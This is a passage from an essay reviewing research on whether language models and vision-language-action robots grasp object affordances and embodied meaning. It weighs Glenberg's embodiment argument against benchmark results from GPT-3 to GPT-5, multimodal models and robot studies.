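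GPT-3 had probably learned more than the gap between 0.13 and 0.34 suggests. Surprisal measures how likely a writer is to put a word in a given place, while the students rated how much sense the sentence made. Writers seldom mention drying feet on a shirt, even if it works well.

Jones and colleagues are unsure whether the missing body explains the gap. They say the results are equally consistent with the models lacking innate knowledge about concepts, a capacity for deliberate reasoning, or an internal workspace for storing and retrieving intermediate results. More data and larger models might also close the gap. They suggest testing whether people's sensitivity comes from their bodies by limiting people's physical experience with the relevant objects, or by giving them a second task that occupies the non-linguistic systems they may use to imagine a scene.

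### From three questions to twenty new tasks

The 2023 essay in The Conversation turned three of the scenarios into plain questions. GPT-3 chose a stone over a paper map for fanning coals, a hairpin over a warm thermos for smoothing a wrinkled skirt, and a hamburger bun over a paper sandwich wrapper for covering one's hair at work. GPT-4 answered all three correctly. Glenberg and Jones could not repeat the full analysis on GPT-4 because they had no access to the probabilities it assigned to words.

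The jump from none right to three right looks larger than it is, since they had picked questions that GPT-3 failed. The example they then used against GPT-4, a cup and a lightbulb with their bottoms cut off, has the same problem. It is clever, because removing the bottom turns the cup into a tube but the bulb into a small glass bowl. But inventing questions until a model fails shows only that it makes mistakes, and gives very little information about how often it makes them.

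In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) asked people and models to choose a substitute for a missing tool, such as a plant pot to hold a hot cup of coffee when there is no mug sleeve. Children aged three to seven chose correctly 85.2% of the time and adults 95.7%. In the published version, GPT-4 scored 75.9% and GPT-3.5 58.9%.

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, note that the children in that study were further behind the adults than GPT-4 was behind the children, yet nobody concluded that children cannot innovate. Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new, harder tasks of the same design. Each offered one object that would work, two that people associate with the missing tool but that would not work, and one irrelevant object. For example, one task was to take a hot cake out of the oven without oven mittens, and the options were a beach towel,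 a saucepan lid, a chef's hat and a balloon.

When the researchers told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to name only its choice, it scored about 12 points below the average of the 100 human participants. They then asked it to write out its reasoning before answering, a method called chain-of-thought prompting, and to assess each object separately. Its score rose to 85%, within a point of the human average.

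A second experiment, with 296 people, asked an open question instead of asking for only the object's name, so the models could explain their answers even without chain-of-thought prompting. It also added a condition with nine options, in which four of the wrong objects were associated with the tool.

| | Four options | Nine options |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 71.0% |
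| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 86.0% | not run |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 65.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chain of thought | 81.0% | not run |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 35.3% |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 52.3% | not run |
| Guessing | 25% | 11% |

Scores fell by about the same amount for people and the two better models when the number of options rose from four to nine. If GPT-4o had scored well on four options mainly through lucky guesses, its score should have fallen more than people's did.

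The written answers show how the older models differed from the newer ones. When asked how to carry water without a glass, GPT-3.5 rejected a swimming cap in one answer because the cap is "designed to keep water out rather than hold it in". It identified the relevant property but failed to apply it to a new use. GPT-4o chose the cap every time.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both failed at one task, which was to choose a tool for cutting a cucumber into cubes without a knife. While 80% of people chose a ruler, the models usually chose a peeler on the grounds that a ruler isn't sharp enough. A ruler is too blunt for most cutting but thin and hard enough for soft food, and Gjerde and colleagues suggest that this may be hard to learn without handling such things. That is plausible, but this was one item in twenty, and they singled it out after seeing the results. The models' answer is also not absurd,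 since a peeler has a real blade.

### What the gain from written reasoning suggests

Chain-of-thought prompting gave GPT-4o no new experience of objects. The model already had what it needed to give the extra correct answers, but it did not give them when it replied in one word. Jones and colleagues had listed a lack of deliberate reasoning and a lack of somewhere to keep intermediate results as alternative explanations, and both fit this result better than the lack of a body does. The gain was smaller in the second experiment, where the ordinary prompt already allowed longer answers, so the room to write may matter more than the instruction.

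GPT-4o's written answers also bear on Glenberg and Robertson's 2000 argument against arbitrary symbols. The model lists an object's properties, weighs them against the job and picks the best fit, much like the constraint satisfaction that Glenberg and Robertson said could not work. But their objection was that such a system could never tell a sensible idea with a low score from nonsense, and multiple-choice tasks do not test that. A model that has to choose among a beach towel, a lid, a hat and a balloon only needs to rank them. The students in the 2000 study had to rate how much sense the matchbook made, and they rated it close to the lowest possible score.

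Adak, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *TEXT2AFFORD*, came closer to an absolute test. They took 2,368 pairs of a sentence and an object and asked whether a person could perform each of 15 actions on the object, such as lifting it or sitting on it. The answer depends on the sentence, because a person can roll an apple but not an apple logo. The language models tested, including ChatGPT and Llama 3, were less than 55% accurate, while untrained annotators were right about 88% of the time on a sample. These models are now old, and the test used a fixed list of actions, so it didn't cover inventive new uses.

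OpenAI trained GPT-4o on images as well as text, so its score counts against the idea that a model needs hands to judge new uses, but leaves open whether text alone would have been enough. The comparison with GPT-3.5 cannot settle this, because GPT-4o is also newer and differs in other ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. The clearest evidence about text alone in this line of experiments is still GPT-3's modest success in 2022.

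### Test items on the open web

Glenberg and Robertson put all their scenarios on a public web page in 2000, two decades before OpenAI trained GPT-3. A participant at the 2022 Santa Fe workshop worried that GPT-3 had learned from them. According to Millhouse and colleagues, Jones answered that there was no way to know, but that AI systems had done worse on other tests when developers removed the test items from the training data.

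Having test items in its training data probably helped GPT-3 little. The published materials contained the sensible and senseless versions together, so training on them should have made both more familiar, and GPT-3 still got at least three items badly wrong. The risk is greater for later models because the 2023 essay printed its questions with the right answers. Gjerde and colleagues avoided this by writing new tasks, but they have now published those too. A good score on any of these items from a current model would be hard to interpret.

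New items do not entirely remove the difficulty because, as Gjerde and colleagues concede, a model's training text probably includes many examples of familiar objects being put to unfamiliar uses. Much then depends on how closely the training text must match the task for Glenberg and Jones to call a success faked. If the text has to describe someone sweeping a floor with a wig, GPT-4o's success on that task is evidence against them. If the text only has to say that wigs are made of hair and brooms have bristles, the model has done roughly what a person would do after seeing hair and using a broom, but never sweeping with a wig.

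### Harder tests in 2026

In *AFFORDANCE 20Q*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) hid the object to keep models from relying on memorised uses. The model sees eight possible affordances, such as conducting heat or piercing, and has to work out which one the hidden object has. It may ask up to 20 yes/no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface. The test has 1,009 games covering 454 objects.

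The best of 15 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, won 45.9% of its games, and OpenAI's GPT-5 won 35.5%. Five people who played a subset of the games won 64.2%. When the researchers gave models the object's name and a single multiple-choice question, scores rose to between 54.6% and 75.6%, so the models relied heavily on knowing what the object was.

But the hidden game also tests how well a player asks questions. The models learned something useful from their first five or so questions and almost nothing after that. Some of the gap between models and people may therefore reflect poor questioning rather than ignorance of what sharp or hollow things can do. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 date from 2025, so their scores may understate what the newest models can do.

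Jiang and colleagues also altered the objects in 30 games, such as by making a blade soft and flexible, so that the usual affordance became a wrong answer. Models rarely chose that answer. Qwen3-14B, a small text-only model, won 15 of the altered games, while guessing would win about four. Thirty games is a small sample, but a model that only recalled what objects are usually used for would have done badly on them.

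*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify an object that would solve a problem, the part of it to use, and the property that makes that part suitable. For example, a key can open a sealed box because its tip is rigid and sharp. Ten recent models could often pick a plausible object, but performance dropped by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part or property. Chain-of-thought prompting helped little.

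In a pilot study, the same team asked GPT-4.1-mini to solve 100 household problems using the objects at hand. Step-by-step reasoning about parts and properties raised its average feasibility score only from 3.44 to 3.52 out of 5. GPT-4o may have gained more from written reasoning because choosing among four objects is easier than devising a plan. Qian and colleagues built their answer key largely automatically, so a model might lose credit for naming a different part that would work. Even so, their results suggest that a model that chooses the correct object may not have the right reason for choosing it.

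### Passing a test and explaining human judgments

A model passes one of these tests if it chooses the right objects, but to explain how people judge, it would also have to do well and badly on the same items as people, and for the same reasons. GPT-4o's average of 85% is almost identical to the human average, but the model scored perfectly on the swimming cap and the wig and almost always failed a cucumber task that four out of five people got right.

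People also describe their method differently from models. When Gjerde and colleagues asked participants how they had solved the tasks, 65% said they had visualised the objects, 23% that they had reasoned about properties and 12% that they had relied on intuition. The first figure fits Glenberg's argument, although people are not always right about how they think. Those who reported reasoning about properties described something close to what GPT-4o writes, so people and models may not differ as sharply as he supposes.

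The later scores therefore undercut at least the strong form of Glenberg's claim about correct judgments, that models can only fake affordances they have read about. Models without bodies now choose suitable objects for unfamiliar jobs far more often than chance, and sometimes about as often as people. That claim now rests on particular gaps, such as those involving blunt rulers and the working parts of tools, which better models may close. These tests have done little to weaken his claim that people and models reach their answers differently, because the evidence for it is the pattern of errors, which can differ even when the averages match.

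## Whether models that see and act answer the argument

If words need a connection to something other than words, one remedy is to add pictures. In 1997, Landauer and Dumais suggested adding columns for pictures, some with rabbits and some without, to LSA's table of word counts. They would then fill in a few cells where the rows for "rabbit" and "hare" crossed the columns for rabbit pictures. The program had already learned from text that rabbits are furry, fast and something like dogs, so they expected a few pairings to be enough.

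Glenberg and Robertson objected that nobody had built such a program. They also said that it would have to identify which pictures contained rabbits before it could fill in the right cells, so the proposal presupposed a solution to the symbol grounding problem. They compared the program to a child who hears language only from television, and cited evidence that children cannot learn a language this way, even though television supplies both words and scenes. They thought that even without these difficulties, the information in the enlarged table would in principle be insufficient for understanding ordinary language.

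Children's failure to learn some things from television was never strong evidence that a program would fail to learn them from a screen. LLMs have since learned to write fluent English from text alone, which no child could do.

Glenberg and Jones used the comparison more gently in their 2023 essay for The Conversation. They wrote that a model with access to images might be like a child who learns from television, which is easier than learning from the radio, but that humanlike understanding would still require "the crucial opportunity to interact with the world." They described projects in which language models generate physics simulations, act in physical environments or write plans for robots as "crucial steps" towards embodied language understanding. They now treated pictures as a partial solution instead of a false one, and their main demand was for interaction.

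### How a model gets from pictures to movements

Developers have long since built what Landauer and Dumais described. In one common method, one network turns an image into a vector and another does the same for a caption. Training moves the vectors of an image and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart. Nobody has to mark where a rabbit is in an image or which word names it, because over millions of pairs the word "rabbit" keeps appearing with the same kind of shape. To let a language model use images, developers connect the image network to it through an adapter, which converts the network's output into a form that the language model can process along with words.

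This answers much of the objection about knowing which pictures contain rabbits. People still write the captions, so the machine depends on their ability to recognise a rabbit. But a child whose father points at a rabbit depends on him in the same way.

A vision-language-action model adds robot movements to the training data. Van Duijn and colleagues describe its output as a special kind of language made up of commands that steer a robot. Google's PaLM-E, from early 2023, mostly wrote plans in words for other software to carry out. RT-2, which Google announced that July, generated the robot's actions directly. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) calls RT-2 the robotics world's "GPT-3 moment".

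*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's current model, of the same name, as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. *CLIFT* (2026) describes how an earlier model in the same family controls a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with multi-fingered hands.

The model receives images from two cameras in the robot's head, one of them wide-angle, along with the positions of the upper-body joints, the tilt and heading of the torso, and the height of the base. From these it plans the next 1.6 seconds of movement. It sets target angles for the arm and hand joints, but only a walking speed and a heading for the legs. A separate controller, trained by trial and error, converts the plan into commands for every joint and keeps the robot from falling over. After 1.6 seconds, the model takes in new images and plans again.

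Such a system meets the minimum that the 2000 argument seemed to require, because the word "cup" in an instruction affects where its hand goes, and its camera images affect what the hand does next.

### What robots do with unfamiliar things

The success rates of recent robots depend heavily on the task. *τ* (2026) presents a model with a sense of touch. It wiped a whiteboard clean in 95% of trials with the eraser it had trained on and 90% with two new ones. It succeeded in only 40% of trials at inserting the USB drive it had trained on, and in 25% and 35% with two others. *Spatial Representation Distillation and Knowledge Routing for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents SPARK-VLA, which averaged 60% at picking up and placing six objects, five of them unfamiliar. It succeeded only 40% of the time with a blue cup, after training on a red one. It also fully carried out six of nine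 new instructions.

*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports that another model, VLAct, scored 82.5% on altered versions of long tasks, with credit for each completed step, while a comparison model scored 47.5%. Entirely new tasks are harder. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that π0.5, a 2025 model from Physical Intelligence, succeeded at unseen tasks 24% of the time. It could sometimes turn off a light or close a microwave, but it failed to close a laptop.

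These rates are weak evidence about whether a model understands which actions an object allows. Any recent chatbot can correctly answer that a blue cup holds coffee as well as a red one, and that a USB drive goes into a port. The robots more likely failed to see the object accurately or to control a hand, and a person with shaky hands might also fail to insert the drive.

*Colosseum V2* (2026) reports a more troubling result about language. When researchers reworded π0.5's instructions for two-armed tasks without changing their meaning, its success rate fell by 63.6% relative to the original wording. Removing the instructions altogether cut it by 72.2%. Since a paraphrase did nearly as much harm as no instruction, the model has probably linked particular phrases to particular movements, which is a poor sort of grounding. For this model at least, having a body did not produce a robust understanding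 of instructions.

These robots are also an imperfect test of Glenberg's theory. On his account, people understand words through what they have already learned to do. A vision-language-action model usually learns in the reverse order, because its developers start with a model that has learned words from text and images and then train it to move. SPARK-VLA's developers caution that its success with new objects and instructions does not show that their training in spatial geometry enriched the language model's knowledge of meaning. The robot mostly uses what the language model had already learned.

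A better test would be to train one copy of a language model on robot data and another on video of the same scenes, then ask both in words about newspapers, matchbooks and cold wind. If the first copy did better, it would have learned something from acting that the second did not learn from watching. Robot developers have little reason to run this experiment, because they want to know whether the robot can complete physical tasks, such as putting a cup on a shelf.

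### Whether sensory training makes models more humanlike

There is more evidence about sight. In 2024 Cameron Jones, Glenberg's co-author, published *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* with Benjamin Bergen and Sean Trott. They adapted experiments that psychologists had used to look for mental simulation in people. These experiments use sentences that imply a detail without mentioning it, as a sentence about an eagle in the sky implies outstretched wings. The multimodal models picked up implied colour and shape, but not size, orientation or loudness, and could not fully account for people's responses.

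Xu and colleagues started with ratings that people had given thousands of words on 18 scales, such as how pleasant a thing is, how much people experience it by smell, and how much they experience it through actions of the foot or leg. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini for the same ratings. At first they kept getting the reply that the models had no body, so they asked instead how much human beings experience each thing. The study therefore measured knowledge about human experience, which a system could have without the experience itself.

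They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another. On the scales that did not concern the senses or movement, they found no evidence that the model agreed less well in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4, which had trained on images.

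GPT-4 also improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision. The strength of a scale's link to vision explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. These results suggest that seeing helps, but each newer model differed from the older one in many undisclosed ways, and Xu and colleagues say the effect of vision is hard to isolate. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this as further support for their finding that models handle sensory and motor features poorly, but it also suggests that GPT-4 might have improved without images.

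Comparing a language model with a multimodal model built from it removes some, but not all, of these differences. Two studies made this comparison using plain-text questions and reached opposite conclusions.

For *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses. One asks whether a person's elbows are higher or lower than their hips when they stand with their hands behind their back. In four pairs, each matching a multimodal model with the language model it was built from, the multimodal models scored only 2.32 percentage points higher on average. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69.04%, while people scored 86.00%. Models did worse on questions about sight than on those about the other senses.

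Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, found much larger gains when they compared Meta's Llama models with the Llama Vision models. On standard tests of school science, common sense and similar subjects, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 77.5% for the smaller pair and from 78.8% to 85.5% for the larger. The gap was widest on the most concrete questions, as one would expect if images teach a model about physical things.

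It is odd, though, that vision helps a lot on general quizzes but little on questions about what things look, sound and feel like. Meta says its engineers added the image layers without changing the language model's own weights, to keep its text abilities the same. If that is true of the versions Roy and colleagues tested, the gains probably come from something other than sight, such as a difference in later training. Yang and colleagues' result is safer to rely on, although their models are older.

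Vision training may also leave a model with information that it doesn't use. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that multimodal models fail to use their visual representations when they work on text, but that training a model on its own outputs can help.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, found a subtler effect when they compared three such pairs with recordings of 52 people reading science articles in a brain scanner. Over the whole cortex, the multimodal models predicted brain activity no better than the language models did. In two of the pairs, the multimodal model was modestly better at predicting when readers' eyes jumped back to earlier words. In the same two pairs, its advantage in predicting brain activity grew as sentences became more visual, but how visual a sentence was explained only 2% to 3% of the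 variation between sentences. Sight may therefore make a model's processing slightly more humanlike where Glenberg would look for such an effect, but the effect is too small to give much support to a theory.

Newer and larger models have not closed the gap with people. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list what came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into sensory and motor, emotional and internal, social, and purely verbal associations, then measured how closely models and people matched in which words drew each kind. The highest correlation between a model and people was 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions and internal states than people did, and their answers resembled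 one another's far more than they resembled people's.

When the researchers asked the models directly how strongly each word relates to colour, emotion, movement and so on, the best model scored 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people. The models evidently contain a good deal of information about how people connect words to experience, but it doesn't appear in their answers unless prompted. This supports Glenberg's claim that models reach their answers differently, but it is weak evidence that they lack the information.

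### Sight and the case against text

If models understood language better when they could also see, that would support Glenberg's claim that text leaves something out. It would also weaken his claim that understanding requires a body, because it would suggest that a machine can get some of what is missing from a camera, without having hands or feeling hunger.

If text-only models did just as well, Glenberg's claim about text would be weaker. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) had already used GPT models' judgments to set a lower limit on how much perceptual information language contains. Yang and colleagues' small average gain also counts against his claim. But their models fell well short of people, whether they used text alone or text with pictures. Glenberg can say that the models lack action, while a defender of text can say that they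 lack better training. Xu and colleagues' two explanations for the especially poor match on movement allow either answer: people may need bodily experience to represent actions, or they may write about their movements less.

### Purposes and ways of life

A robot's body does not obviously satisfy the demand that Glenberg and Jones made in 2023. In Glenberg's theory, affordances depend on the particular body, so a robot that worked out a chair's affordances would learn what a robot can do with it, not what a person can. The G1 has hands, but its legs don't ache and it doesn't need to rest. Glenberg and Robertson trace meaning to action that helps an animal survive and reproduce, whereas the G1 gets its goals from instructions and is no worse off if the cup breaks.

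Parts of the demand can be tested. What an object is good for depends on the goal, so a researcher can vary the goal and see whether a model's choice changes. A researcher could also build two robots that are identical except that one has to keep itself charged and undamaged, then check whether that robot comes to understand talk of hunger or danger more like people do. Piantadosi and Hill, who reject most of Glenberg's argument, also expect agency to enrich a machine's understanding.

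"Ways of life" is harder to define. People who have never worked in a fast-food restaurant understand why the staff cover their hair. People born blind learn a good deal from what others tell them about how things look, although Yang and colleagues cite a study in which blind people had trouble sorting animals by colour. Nobody concludes that blind people lack humanlike understanding, so the argument cannot require every human sense or experience. Glenberg and Jones do not say how much of a human life would be enough, and without a standard no robot could clearly pass or fail.
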